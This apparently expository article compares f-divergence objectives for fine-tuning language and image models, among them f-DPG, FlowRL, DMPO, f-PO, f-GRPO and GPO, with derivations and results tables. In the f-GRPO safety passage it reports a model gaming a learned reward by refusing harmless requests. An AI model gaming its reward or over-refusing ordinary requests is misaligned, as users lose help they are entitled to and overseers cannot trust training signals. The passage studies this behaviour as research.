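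Reverse KL has the opposite weakness. It cannot be used with hard constraints, and even with a reward-tilted target it can produce large negative values. In the sentiment experiment below, the reward is the log of a classifier's probability φ that a text is positive, and β = 0.1, so the target multiplies the reference by φ^10. For a text with φ = 0.01, the reward term alone is −46, whereas the value under JS never goes below −0.69.

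The TV pseudo-reward never takes extreme values, but its noise does not shrink as the policy approaches the target. A text with p/π = 1.01 gets +0.5 and one with p/π = 0.99 gets −0.5, even though the policy's probability for each is within about 1% of the target's. The other three pseudo-rewards become nearly constant as the policy approaches the target.

### Thirteen tasks

Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on thirteen tasks with eight metrics. Most experiments used GPT-2 small, whose size the paper gives as 127 million parameters in one place and 117 million in another. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers tuned the training settings for forward KL and reused them for the other divergences, which should have favored forward KL.

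Eight of the tasks required a particular word: "amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" or "Wikileaks", each used both as a hard constraint and as a reward. In the reference model's output, their frequencies ranged from one text in 1,000 for "amazing" to about one in 125,000 for "Wikileaks". Training with forward KL gave the worst results on every divergence measured, including forward KL.

The table shows averages for the sentiment task and the word tasks. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a separate language model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. Reverse KL's results in the word tasks can only come from the reward-tilted targets.

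| Divergence | Sentiment: entropy | Sentiment: self-BLEU | Sentiment: perplexity | Words: texts with the word | Words: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 159.1 | 0.62 | 58.9 | 45% | 90.6 |
| JS | 158.0 | 0.64 | 59.7 | 66% | 79.5 |
| TV | 157.6 | 0.65 | 59.5 | 60% | 80.5 |
| Reverse KL | 151.0 | 0.70 | 53.2 | 60% | 79.5 |

The share of texts containing the word has a reported spread of 9 to 20 percentage points, so the order of JS, TV and reverse KL is uncertain. Self-BLEU in the word tasks was 0.66 or 0.67 for all four divergences, so JS produced the word more often than forward KL with no measurable loss of variety.

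On sentiment, reverse KL was mode-seeking, as expected. It reached the highest average sentiment score and by far the lowest reverse KL from the target, but it did not reduce the other three divergences, and its texts were the least varied. Training with JS gave the best overall results across the four divergences. The researchers tested larger models only on this task. Sentiment scores rose with model size, and the ranking of the divergences mostly stayed the same. This is evidence that the differences are not specific to one small model, though even the largest model, at 1.5 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

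Reverse KL, rather than JS, gave the best results on one distributional task, though apparently with somewhat lower entropy, and forward KL again did worst. The task was to fine-tune a GPT-2 model trained on biographies so that half of its texts had more female than male pronouns and all of them mentioned science.

The other distributional task concerned regard, a classifier's score for how favorably a text describes a group. GPT-2's texts about Muslims averaged 0.385 and its texts about Christians 0.568, and the goal was to raise the lower score to match the higher one. Training raised the ratio of the two scores from 0.677 to 0.801 on average across the methods, a little over a third of the way to equality. The reference was already close to the target, so TV's pseudo-rewards were mostly noise, and TV converged poorly.

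The last two tasks used prompts. A small T5 model was trained to write news summaries with at least four named entities, all of which appeared in the article, and a small GPT-Neo model was trained to complete Python functions so that they compiled. JS came closer to the target than forward KL on both. The summaries also overlapped more with human-written ones, which were never used in training.

### How JS can beat forward KL at its own objective

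Training on a different divergence can give a lower forward KL than training on forward KL itself, because the optimizer takes a limited number of noisy steps and the other divergence's gradient may be less noisy. Both divergences reach their minimum at p, so reducing one usually reduces the other. If the optimizer finds the best policy, training on forward KL should give the lowest forward KL.

Go and colleagues tested whether the model's limited capacity could explain the result instead. They took a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on movie reviews and trained it to match the original GPT-2, which it can represent exactly because the two have the same architecture. Forward KL still performed well behind the other divergences, and the model's TV distance from the target even grew. With reverse KL, the model lost entropy early in training but later recovered it and converged to the target, so the early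 loss came from the path that training took.

Larger batches reduced the noise under forward KL, but forward KL still did worse than the other divergences at a batch size of 2,048. Adding a baseline helped every divergence, and it helped reverse KL the most.

One weakness of these results is that the divergences were estimated from the policy's samples. If the policy almost never produces some part of the target, the samples will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low. Xun and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting exact samples from the targets. They drew 50 million responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B to each of 20 prompts, then used simple text rules to find behaviors such as profanity or switching to Chinese. Each target was the model's own distribution conditional on a behavior, which is a hard constraint. They chose 21 combinations of prompt and behavior, in which the probability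 of the behavior ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in 10.

On 12 of these tasks, with about 500,000 model runs each, JS was no better than forward KL. The average forward KL from the target was 35.6 nats after training on JS and 35.1 after training on forward KL, and the average reverse KL was 75.1 and 66.2, respectively. These averages include penalty scores for training runs that produced the behavior less than 10% of the time, which happened in 6 of the 12 JS runs and 4 of the 12 forward KL runs. These failures were most common on the rarest behaviors. On one easier task, which required a dash that 2.5% of responses already contained, JS did slightly better, with a forward KL of 6.8 against 6.9 and a reverse KL of 6.8 against 8.2.

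Ordinary fine-tuning, which sampled from the original model and trained on the responses that showed the behavior, did much better than either. Across all 21 tasks at the same budget, its average forward KL was 10.0, versus 36.4 for f-DPG with forward KL. The two methods have the same expected gradient, but fine-tuning weights all target samples equally, while f-DPG weights its samples by p/π. This supports the noise explanation, but not the conclusion that JS is the best remedy.

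### Explicit targets for reasoning models

Most work on explicit targets in 2025 and 2026 concerns mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. A model trained only to maximize reward may settle on one way of solving a problem, and researchers hope that a target covering many correct solutions will prevent this. A target concentrated on a few responses cannot. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) defines its target with a hard constraint that keeps only the reference model's correct answers, and trains toward that target with f-DPG and alpha-divergences.

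FlowRL, a method that several later papers use for comparison, has a reward-tilted target and minimizes a squared error:

(log Z(x) + log(π/π_ref) − r/β)².

A small network learns log Z(x) for each prompt during training. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) says this kind of objective encourages the policy to cover more modes, and shows that the learned Z also estimates how often the policy solves a problem.

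But the expression inside the square is log(π/p) plus the error in log Z. When the responses come from the current policy and stay fixed during the update, the average gradient is twice that of reverse KL, and the error in log Z drops out like any other baseline. FlowRL then has the same goal as ordinary KL-penalized training. (The equivalence is not exact in practice, because FlowRL divides the log-ratio by the length of the response.)

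An experiment in *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fits this analysis. Replacing the learned log Z with random numbers gave an average accuracy of 36.19%, compared with 35.61% for the learned version. The network that learns log Z also made training unstable, with the gradient norm exceeding one million in 55 of 421 steps. GFlowRL instead estimates log Z by averaging r/β − log(π/π_ref) over the responses already sampled for the prompt. This estimate is too low by KL(π‖p) on average, but it works well as a baseline. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a rating of 2,048 on the programming contest site Codeforces, 144 points above FlowRL.

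The error in log Z matters if the responses come from an older policy, because the average of ∇log π over those responses is generally not zero. *DISA* (2026) shows that a wrong, fixed Z can then prevent training from settling at the target. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies a method that replaces log Z with the average reward divided by the temperature. The two can be far apart. If half the responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, at a temperature of 0.1, the replacement is 5, while log Z is 9.3.

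LAD uses a broader range of divergences. Its target is a recent copy of the policy, tilted by exp(A/η). The advantage A measures how much better a response did than others to the same prompt, and η controls the strength of the tilt. The gradient again has the form of f-DPG. Because training periodically replaces the copy with a newer one, the target moves, and repeated tilts in the same direction make it more concentrated.

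With JS, LAD raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 40.08%, compared with 37.28% for both GRPO and FlowRL. Its pass@32, the share of problems that at least one of 32 attempts solved, was 65.76%, 2.63 points above FlowRL's. A GPT-4 judge also rated its solutions more diverse, giving them 2.58, compared with 2.38 for FlowRL and 2.04 for GRPO.

Li and Li also compared six divergences and found that TV, JS and Hellinger distance generally gave better results than forward KL, reverse KL and their sum. They attribute this to TV, JS and Hellinger being "strict", meaning that they force the two distributions to match exactly, but both KLs are also zero only when the distributions are equal. The size of the pseudo-rewards is a more plausible reason. When π gives a response much less probability than p does, Hellinger's pseudo-reward grows with the square root of p/π,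 while forward KL's grows with p/π itself.

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) aim for the coverage of forward KL with a method called DMPO. For each prompt, DMPO samples a group of responses and gives each one a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is its reward and α is a temperature. With α = 1 and rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the target shares are 37%, 37%, 13% and 13%. DMPO adds the squared difference between these and the policy's shares to the GRPO loss. The squared error avoids forward KL's extreme weights.

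However, DMPO calculates the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token, so that long responses are not at a disadvantage. This means the shares differ from the policy's actual relative probabilities. If two 400-token responses have rewards of 1 and 0, matching the target at α = 1 requires their average log-probabilities to differ by 1, which makes the better response e^400 times as likely as the worse one. The paper's claim that a perfect match makes the policy sample in proportion to exp(r/α) therefore does not hold, and the added term is better understood as a regularizer than as forward KL to the target.

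DMPO improved results. The main test was a set of hard optimization problems, such as finding short routes, presented as images. The quality ratio compares each solution with a conventional solver's and counts invalid solutions as zero.

| Method | Valid solutions | Quality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.7% | 38.4% |
| FlowRL | 58.6% | 38.9% |
| DMPO | 61.9% | 43.1% |
| DMPO with JS instead of squared error | 57.4% | 38.6% |
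| DMPO's matching term without GRPO | 57.1% | 38.5% |

On six mathematics benchmarks, DMPO averaged 44.5%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO and 40.2% for FlowRL. These scores measure solution quality, which can improve without greater diversity. DMPO's policy had lower entropy than GRPO's during training, which the researchers interpret as confident, structured reasoning. GRPO's responses also shrank to fewer than 200 tokens while DMPO's stayed near 400, so some of DMPO's gain may have come from avoiding this shortening.

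## Measuring distance from the optimal policy: f-PO and f-GRPO

f-DPG can fit a policy to any explicit target, but it needs a score for every text and fresh samples throughout training. f-PO aims at the reverse KL optimum, p(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), and can learn from preference pairs alone. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, keep reverse KL as the penalty toward the reference, so p remains the goal, and change only the divergence between the policy and p. f-DPO instead changes the penalty, and with it the best policy.

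### A preference pair as two distributions

A pair has only two responses, so a distribution over it is a single number, the chosen response's share. A softmax over the two implicit rewards gives the policy's version of that share:

q = σ(m), where m = β log u_w − β log u_l.

The true rewards give the target share, t = σ(r_w − r_l), which is the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen response wins. If the policy equals p, then β log u differs from r only by a constant, so q = t for every pair. f-PO minimizes the f-divergence between the two distributions:

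t f(q/t) + (1 − t) f((1 − q)/(1 − t)).

Most datasets record only which response won, so t is unknown and f-PO sets it to 1 − ε, with ε = 0.001 in its smaller experiments. If a reward model is available, f-PO can instead draw K responses from the reference and apply the softmax to all of them. As K grows, the loss approaches a divergence over all texts between a distribution proportional to π^β π_ref^(1−β) and one proportional to π_ref exp(r). The two distributions are equal exactly when π = p.

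With f(u) = −log u, which gives forward KL, the loss for a pair is

−(1 − ε) log q − ε log(1 − q) + constant.

As ε goes to 0, this becomes −log σ(m), the DPO loss. With f(u) = u log u, which gives reverse KL, it is

q log(q/(1 − ε)) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/ε).

This is the loss of EXO (efficient exact optimization), which Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*. EXO needs a positive ε, because otherwise the second term is infinite. The f-PO paper uses the opposite names, calling DPO's direction reverse KL and EXO's forward KL.

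### One pair under two divergences

Suppose β = 0.1 and training has made the chosen response e^5 (about 148) times as likely as before and the rejected one e^5 times less likely. Then m = 1 and q = 0.731, while the target is 0.999. The two losses are

- forward KL: 0.999 log(0.999/0.731) + 0.001 log(0.001/0.269) = 0.31;
- reverse KL: 0.731 log(0.731/0.999) + 0.269 log(0.269/0.001) = 1.28.

Reverse KL is higher because the policy gives the rejected response a share of 27% and the target gives it only 0.1%.

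Both losses reach their minimum at m = log(0.999/0.001), or about 6.9, but they differ in how strongly they push m upward, as the table shows. The alpha-divergence with α = 0.1 is close to reverse KL.

| Margin m | Share q | Forward KL (DPO) | Alpha, α = 0.1 | Reverse KL (EXO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.34 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.90 | 1.16 |
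| 5 | 99.3% | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

The Adam optimizer largely cancels differences in overall scale, so the pattern within each column matters more than comparisons across columns. DPO's gradient is largest for the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly. EXO's gradient is largest near m = −0.3 and nearly zero for badly misranked pairs, which limits the damage from wrong labels but also makes the policy's serious errors hard to correct.

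Smoothed labels also change which policy minimizes the loss. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, and the labels reflect this. DPO's average loss is lowest when A's share is 90%, as under p. EXO's is lowest at m = (0.9 − 0.1) × 6.9 = 5.5, which gives A a share of 99.6%. If the preference is only 60%, EXO's best share is 80%. EXO trained on pairs therefore favors the preferred response more strongly than p does, much as DPO would with a smaller β (2.5 times smaller at a 90% preference). This doesn't happen when a reward model supplies the true value of t.

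### The two KL directions in DPO

DPO's derivation starts from a reverse KL penalty, yet Ji and colleagues say that DPO minimizes forward KL. Both are correct because the two divergences compare the policy with different distributions.

| What the policy is compared with | Where the divergence appears | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Reference π_ref | The penalty that defines p | Reverse, KL(π‖π_ref) |
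| Optimal policy p | The DPO loss, with many scored responses | Forward, KL(p‖π) |
| Optimal policy p | The EXO loss and KL-penalized reinforcement learning | Reverse, KL(π‖p) |

To derive the second row, draw K responses from the reference and give each a target share w_i proportional to exp(r_i/β). The policy's share is u_i/Σu_j. Extending DPO from two responses to K gives the loss

−Σ w_i log(u_i/Σu_j).

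As K grows, weighting by w_i turns an average over the reference into an average over p, and the sum Σu_j approaches K because density ratios average 1 under the reference. The loss therefore approaches −E_p[log u] + log K, which equals KL(p‖π) plus terms that do not depend on the policy. This version applies β to the rewards. If β is applied to the policy's log-ratios instead, as in ordinary DPO, the f-PO limit compares the two modified distributions.

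With only two responses, the forward KL description applies to their relative probabilities, not to the policy as a whole. If two responses to which p assigns high probability both became a thousand times less likely under the policy, KL(p‖π) would rise sharply, but the DPO loss would not change. DPO therefore does not guarantee the mass-covering behavior associated with forward KL.

Forward and reverse KL both have their minimum at p, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls forward KL "the wrong direction" for DPO. Ji and colleagues argue that the choice still matters because a model generating one token at a time cannot represent every reward-tilted distribution, and when it cannot represent p, forward KL spreads probability between the peaks of p. In the f-DPG experiments, the choice mattered even when the model could represent the target exactly.

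### Results on language models

Ji and colleagues first trained GPT-2 large to continue movie reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. EXO earned more reward than DPO at the same KL from the reference, so a weaker penalty alone cannot explain the difference. With a learned reward model, DPO improved when it used four responses per prompt instead of two, but did worse with eight. EXO's results began to level off as the number of responses grew.

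They then trained Pythia 2.8B to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to give helpful replies (part of the HH dataset). Han and colleagues repeated the setup for f-PO with α = 0.1. GPT-4 compared each model's outputs with those of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model and with the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Method | TL;DR: wins against SFT | TL;DR: wins against preferred | HH: wins against SFT | HH: wins against preferred |
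|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 57.0% | 30.5% | 58.0% | 37.0% |
| EXO, pairs | 83.0% | 55.0% | 73.0% | 51.0% |
| f-PO, pairs | 84.0% | 61.5% | 80.5% | 56.0% |
| PPO | 77.0% | 52.0% | 66.5% | 52.0% |
| DPO, reward model | 70.0% | 41.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |
| EXO, reward model | 88.5% | 64.0% | 83.5% | 60.0% |
| f-PO, reward model | 87.5% | 60.0% | 85.0% | 63.5% |

EXO still outperforms DPO when both use a reward model. Smoothed labels cannot explain the advantage in that setting, though it is smaller than the advantage with preference pairs in all four comparisons. The DPO baseline trained on pairs may also have been weak. It won 37.0% of comparisons with the preferred responses in HH, while Kim and colleagues' DPO model, also based on Pythia 2.8B, won 48.5% under somewhat different conditions.

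The evidence that f-PO improves on EXO is weaker. The GPT-4 evaluation used 100 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of up to 5 points. Han and colleagues also chose α = 0.1 because it did best in a sweep on HH. Their table gives EXO's 88.5% as 84.5%, so f-PO appears to beat EXO in a comparison it lost.

The alpha-divergence performed best of the six divergences they tried on HH, and they also used it for larger models. For those models, they replaced the log-ratio margin m with the one from SimPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. SimPO takes the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token and subtracts a fixed margin. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that test how well models follow open-ended instructions.

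| Model | α | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | SimPO | f-PO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO | f-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 0.99 | 15.1% | 21.5% | 23.7% | 10.4% | 16.6% | 16.8% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 0.925 | 26.8% | 32.1% | 32.9% | 16.3% | 21.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 0.99 | 18.2% | 22.0% | 23.5% | 15.9% | 23.4% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 0.99 | 40.3% | 44.7% | 45.3% | 32.6% | 33.8% | 33.5% |

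On MT-Bench, f-PO and SimPO differed by at most 0.2 points out of 10.

Most of the gain over DPO comes from SimPO's margin. f-PO adds an average of 1.3 points to SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, and its largest gain is 4.8 points on Arena-Hard. The best α moved from 0.1, near EXO, to between 0.925 and 0.99, near DPO. With ε = 0.001, the gradient of the loss at α = 0.99 is within about 4% of DPO's at every margin in the earlier table, so for three of the four models f-PO used almost the same loss as SimPO. Tuning or chance could explain much of the remaining difference. Without a reference model in the loss, the margin no longer measures how far the policy is from p.

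### Opposite directions for image generators

The same disagreement about direction appears in work on image generators. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, show that Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for diffusion models, minimizes an upper bound on forward KL. Their alternative, DMPO, uses EXO's pairwise loss. (It is unrelated to the DMPO for reasoning models.)

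Computing the exact margin m for a diffusion model would require averaging over all denoising paths to an image. DMPO instead computes the loss at single steps and averages the results. This gives an upper bound only where the loss is a convex function of m. EXO's loss is convex between m = 0, where training starts, and the loss's minimum, but not for pairs the model clearly misranks.

The table gives ImageReward scores on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset that supplied the 851,293 training pairs. SFT means fine-tuning on the preferred images alone.

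| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.148 | 0.495 | 0.075 | 0.542 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.511 | 0.583 | 0.758 | 0.856 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.979 | – | 1.224 | 1.246 |

DMPO's lead over DPO shrinks from 0.47 on the oldest model to 0.02 on the newest. Forward KL cannot fully explain DPO's low score on the oldest model, because SFT also minimizes a forward KL (from the preferred images to the model) and scored much higher. The comparison on the two older models also favored DMPO, because the researchers picked its best checkpoint but used published checkpoints for DPO.

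In *FlowCPO*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposite change. They label FlowDPO, a close relative of Diffusion-DPO, "implicit reverse KL" and propose a forward KL method instead. Their label refers to yet another comparison, between the policy π and two distributions, π⁺ of preferred images and π⁻ of dispreferred ones. They show that maximizing expected reward is equivalent to minimizing KL(π‖π⁺) − KL(π‖π⁻).

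FlowCPO works on flow models, which turn noise into an image by following a learned velocity v. It combines v with v_old, a slowly updated copy, to form two velocities:

- (1 − b)v_old + bv, which it fits to preferred images;
- (1 + b)v_old − bv, which it fits to dispreferred images.

The second fitting error contains v with a negative sign, so fitting dispreferred images better moves v away from them. Both fitting errors are squared, so the loss cannot fall below zero, whereas a simplified version of FlowDPO subtracts an error and can fall without limit. Under certain smoothness conditions, the FlowCPO loss is an upper bound on the two forward KLs, up to a constant. Its targets are π⁺ and π⁻ rather than p, and it has no penalty for moving away from the reference.

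When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on images it had generated, FlowCPO scored 0.84 on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects and arrangements, compared with 0.81 for FlowDPO and 0.74 for fine-tuning on preferred images. On rendering text, the three methods scored 0.87, 0.74 and 0.70, respectively. FlowCPO's advantage mostly disappeared when the training images came from other models. At its best settings, it led on GenEval with 0.70, compared with 0.68 for fine-tuning, but scored lower than fine-tuning on ImageReward, 1.02 to 1.12.

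According to their papers, DMPO moves from forward to reverse KL and FlowCPO moves from reverse to forward, yet both beat a DPO baseline on the same base model. The direction of the KL alone therefore explains neither improvement well. FlowCPO also beat fine-tuning on preferred images, another forward KL method, which suggests that its use of dispreferred images matters more than the direction.

### Estimating a divergence from samples

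An f-divergence depends on the ratio of two distributions, which is often unknown even when samples from both are available. The variational form avoids the ratio. Define the convex conjugate of f as

f*(s) = the maximum over t of st − f(t).

It follows that f(t) ≥ st − f*(s) for every s and t. For two distributions P and Q, set t = P(y)/Q(y), let s be any function T(y), and average over Q:

D_f(P, Q) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[f*(T)].

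Estimating the right side requires only samples from P and Q. It equals the divergence when T = f'(P/Q), so improving T tightens the estimate. *f-GAN* trains image generators with this bound.

For example, let P be (0.8, 0.2) and Q be (0.4, 0.6). With f(t) = t log t, the conjugate is f*(s) = e^(s−1), and the true divergence is 0.335. Guessing T = (2, 0) gives a lower bound of 0.292. The best choice, T = (1.69, −0.10), gives the exact value.

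### f-GRPO

*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) lets P be a distribution of good responses and Q a distribution of bad ones. It sets T = g(s), where s = β log u is the policy's implicit reward. Tightening the bound then trains the policy by raising s for good responses and lowering it for bad ones.

An increasing link function g maps s, which can be any number, into the range where f* is finite. This range may be limited; for TV, T must lie between −1/2 and 1/2. Together, f and g determine how strongly the loss pushes each response's probability up or down. The table omits the weights and the factor β.

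| Divergence | Maximize for good responses: g(s) | Minimize for bad responses: f*(g(s)) | Downward push on a bad response as s → −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(good‖bad) | s | e^(s−1) | Fades to 0 |
| KL(bad‖good) | −e^(−s) | s − 1 | Stays at 1 |
| JS | log σ(s) + log 2 | −log σ(−s) − log 2 | Fades to 0 |
| Chi-squared | s | s + s²/4 | Reverses below s = −2 |
| TV | σ(s)/2 | σ(s)/2 | Fades to 0 |

JS gives the loss of an ordinary classifier that uses s to tell good responses from bad ones. KL(bad‖good) pushes a bad response's probability down equally hard no matter how improbable the response has become, while chi-squared starts to raise that probability again once s falls below −2.

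For each prompt, f-GRPO samples G responses from a recent copy of the policy, π_old, and computes each response's advantage a_i, its reward minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation. It then minimizes the average over prompts of

−((1 + 1/β)/G) Σ a_i ψ_i,

where ψ_i is w_i⁺ g(s_i) for above-average responses and w_i⁻ f*(g(s_i)) for the rest. The weights w_i⁺ and w_i⁻ come from softmaxes of r − log π_old and −r − log π_old over the group. Subtracting log π_old corrects for how often the policy produces each response, but it can overwhelm the reward. If two responses have log-probabilities of −100 and −120, the correction favors the less likely one by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, whereas a reward difference of 1 contributes a factor of only 2.7. Applied as written to whole responses, the formula would give almost all the weight to the least likely response in the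 group.

The good and bad distributions never overlap, because one contains only above-average responses and the other only below-average ones. Their f-divergence is therefore always at its maximum, which may be infinite, so estimating it provides no information about the policy. The objective is better understood as a way to separate the two groups.

Haldar and colleagues prove that, with suitable links and unlimited samples, each round leaves probability only on responses that were above average in the previous round. After repeated rounds, only the highest-reward responses remain. This goal differs from p, which keeps some probability on everything the reference allows. The proof also assumes that s can grow without limit. But the policy's probabilities must sum to one, so if half of the reference's responses are correct, the density ratio u cannot average more than 2 over them.

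The f-GRPO experiments used Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained on three mathematics datasets with a reward for correct final answers and tested on five benchmarks. For the smaller model trained on LIMR, the most detailed comparison, average accuracy was 37.4% with GRPO and between 37.5% and 38.6% with f-GRPO, with chi-squared performing best. Across all six combinations of model and dataset, JS had the best average rank, 3.0 out of 8, compared with 4.9 for GRPO. The ranks favor f-GRPO but don't show how small the differences are.

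The differences were larger in safety training, where a learned reward model replaced the answer check. Under GRPO, the model learned to exploit this reward by refusing even harmless requests, such as a question about how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. The researchers therefore tried f-HAL, a hybrid that gives equal weight to f-GRPO and the same variational loss on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's combined score for safety and general ability.

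| Divergence | f-GRPO only | Preference data only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(good‖bad) | 40.2 | 51.2 | 53.3 |
| KL(bad‖good) | 47.7 | 63.9 | 66.3 |
| JS | 46.1 | 53.0 | 56.8 |
| Hellinger | 45.1 | 56.9 | 56.2 |
| Chi-squared | 54.6 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
| TV | 37.0 | 58.5 | 64.3 |

GRPO scored 38.2 and DPO 42.7. Adding preference data to f-GRPO raised the score under all six divergences, by 8 to 27 points. Adding f-GRPO to the preference data raised it under four of the six, and under only two for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Most of the protection against reward hacking therefore came from the preference data. The choice of divergence also mattered, since scores with preference data alone ranged from 51.2 to 66.1.

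## The regularization implied by offline preference losses: GPO

The DPO loss contains no KL term, even though its derivation starts from a KL penalty. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO; Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that, early in training, the loss instead keeps the policy near the reference through a squared penalty on the policy's changes, measured on the responses in the dataset. This penalty roughly follows the KL divergence while the policy stays close to the reference, but it does not constrain the policy on responses outside the dataset.

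### Six loss shapes

GPO covers losses that depend on the policy only through the log-ratio difference between the chosen and the rejected response,

ρ = log u_w − log u_l.

GPO's loss for one pair is ℓ(m), where m = βρ is the margin from DPO. The function ℓ must slope downward at m = 0, so that training starts by favoring the chosen response. GPO replaces DPO's ℓ, whereas f-DPO keeps it and replaces the logarithm in the margin.

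Predicting the winner of a pair is a classification problem, and Tang and colleagues took their loss shapes from classification. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives identity preference optimization (IPO), and the hinge loss gives sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) without its supervised term. The other three losses were new to preference training.

The table gives the margin that minimizes the average loss when 90% of people prefer the same response and when everyone does. The last column gives the slope of ℓ at m = 3, which shows in which direction and how strongly training pushes the margin of a pair it has already separated.

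| Loss | ℓ(m) | Curvature ÷ steepness at m = 0 | Best m, 90% agree | Best m, all agree | Slope at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 1/2 | 2.2 | infinite | −0.047 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^m)² | 1/2 | 2.2 | infinite | −0.004 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 1 | 1.1 | infinite | −0.050 |
| Squared (IPO) | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − m)² | 1 | 0.8 | 1 or more | 0 |
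| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | 0 | 1 | 1 or more | 0 |

Tang and colleagues describe GPO as a family of convex losses, but the Savage loss is not convex. *DPO Unchained* (2025) shows that preference optimization does not need convexity.

The logistic and Savage losses reproduce the Bradley–Terry reward gap, log 9. The squared loss gives the difference between 90% and 10%. The hinge loss gives 1 for a majority of any size.

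β also has two scales for IPO. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, give the original loss, (ρ − 1/(2β))², whose minimum is at half the ρ of the version in the table. A β of 0.05 in the original therefore matches 0.1 here.

### The second-order expansion

Let μ be the distribution of the responses in the dataset. For small margins,

E_μ[ℓ(βρ)] ≈ ℓ(0) + ℓ'(0) β E_μ[ρ] + ½ ℓ''(0) β² E_μ[ρ²].

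Since ℓ'(0) is negative, the linear term favors raising the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. The quadratic term is zero at the reference policy and penalizes any change in their relative probability. Tang and colleagues call the average of ½ρ² the μ-weighted squared loss. It plays the same role as the KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

The third column of the table gives the strength of this penalty relative to the preference term. To second order, every smooth loss is equivalent to the squared loss with β multiplied by that number. DPO with β = 0.1 therefore initially behaves like the table's IPO with β = 0.05, or the original IPO with β = 0.025. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, so the expansion gives it no penalty, and its regularization comes from the kink at m = 1.

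The expansion requires m to be small, and a large β does not keep it small. A large β reduces the ρ needed for a given margin, but training still moves m toward the values in the table.

For the logistic loss, Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, derive a split that is exact at every margin. If one response beats the other with probability p, and m is its margin, the average loss is

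−(p − ½)m + log cosh(m/2) + log 2,

where cosh(z) is the average of e^z and e^(−z). The labels affect only the first term. The second is the penalty, which is close to m²/8 for small margins, as in the expansion, but grows only like half of m for large ones.

### Why the penalty is not the KL divergence

If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, the average of ½ρ² equals the variance of log u over the dataset, whereas reverse KL is the mean of log u over the policy's own responses. The variance does not change when log u falls by the same amount for every response in the dataset, and it does not depend on responses outside the dataset.

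Tang and colleagues show that when the responses are sampled from the policy, the gradient of the squared penalty is a constant multiple of the gradient of reverse KL. The same is true of FlowRL's squared error. With a fixed dataset, the squared penalty weights each response by its frequency in the data instead of its probability under the policy. For example, a response that the policy produces 30% of the time but that makes up 1% of the data gets a thirtieth of the weight it would have with the policy's own samples.

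Tang and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with distributions on a line. The reference has three narrow peaks, at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and the policy is the same curve shifted by c. The data come from three narrower peaks at random positions between −1 and 1. Both penalties are zero at c = 0, but the squared penalty has other local minima, some far from c = 0, and their locations differ from those of the KL divergence. Finding such a case took no more than five random draws of the data peaks' positions. A policy that has drifted could settle in one of these minima instead of returning to the reference. However, preference training starts at the reference, where the two penalties agree.

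### A response missing from the data

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset compares only two of them, A and B. Eight in nine people prefer A, and β = 1. DPO's average loss is then lowest when m = log 8.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average DPO loss | Reverse KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Intended result | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
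| Drift to C | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 1.83 |

In the last row, A and B have each lost more than four fifths of their probability to a response that nobody has judged. The GPO loss is the same as in the row above because A is still eight times as likely as B. This holds for any choice of ℓ, since every GPO loss depends only on ρ.

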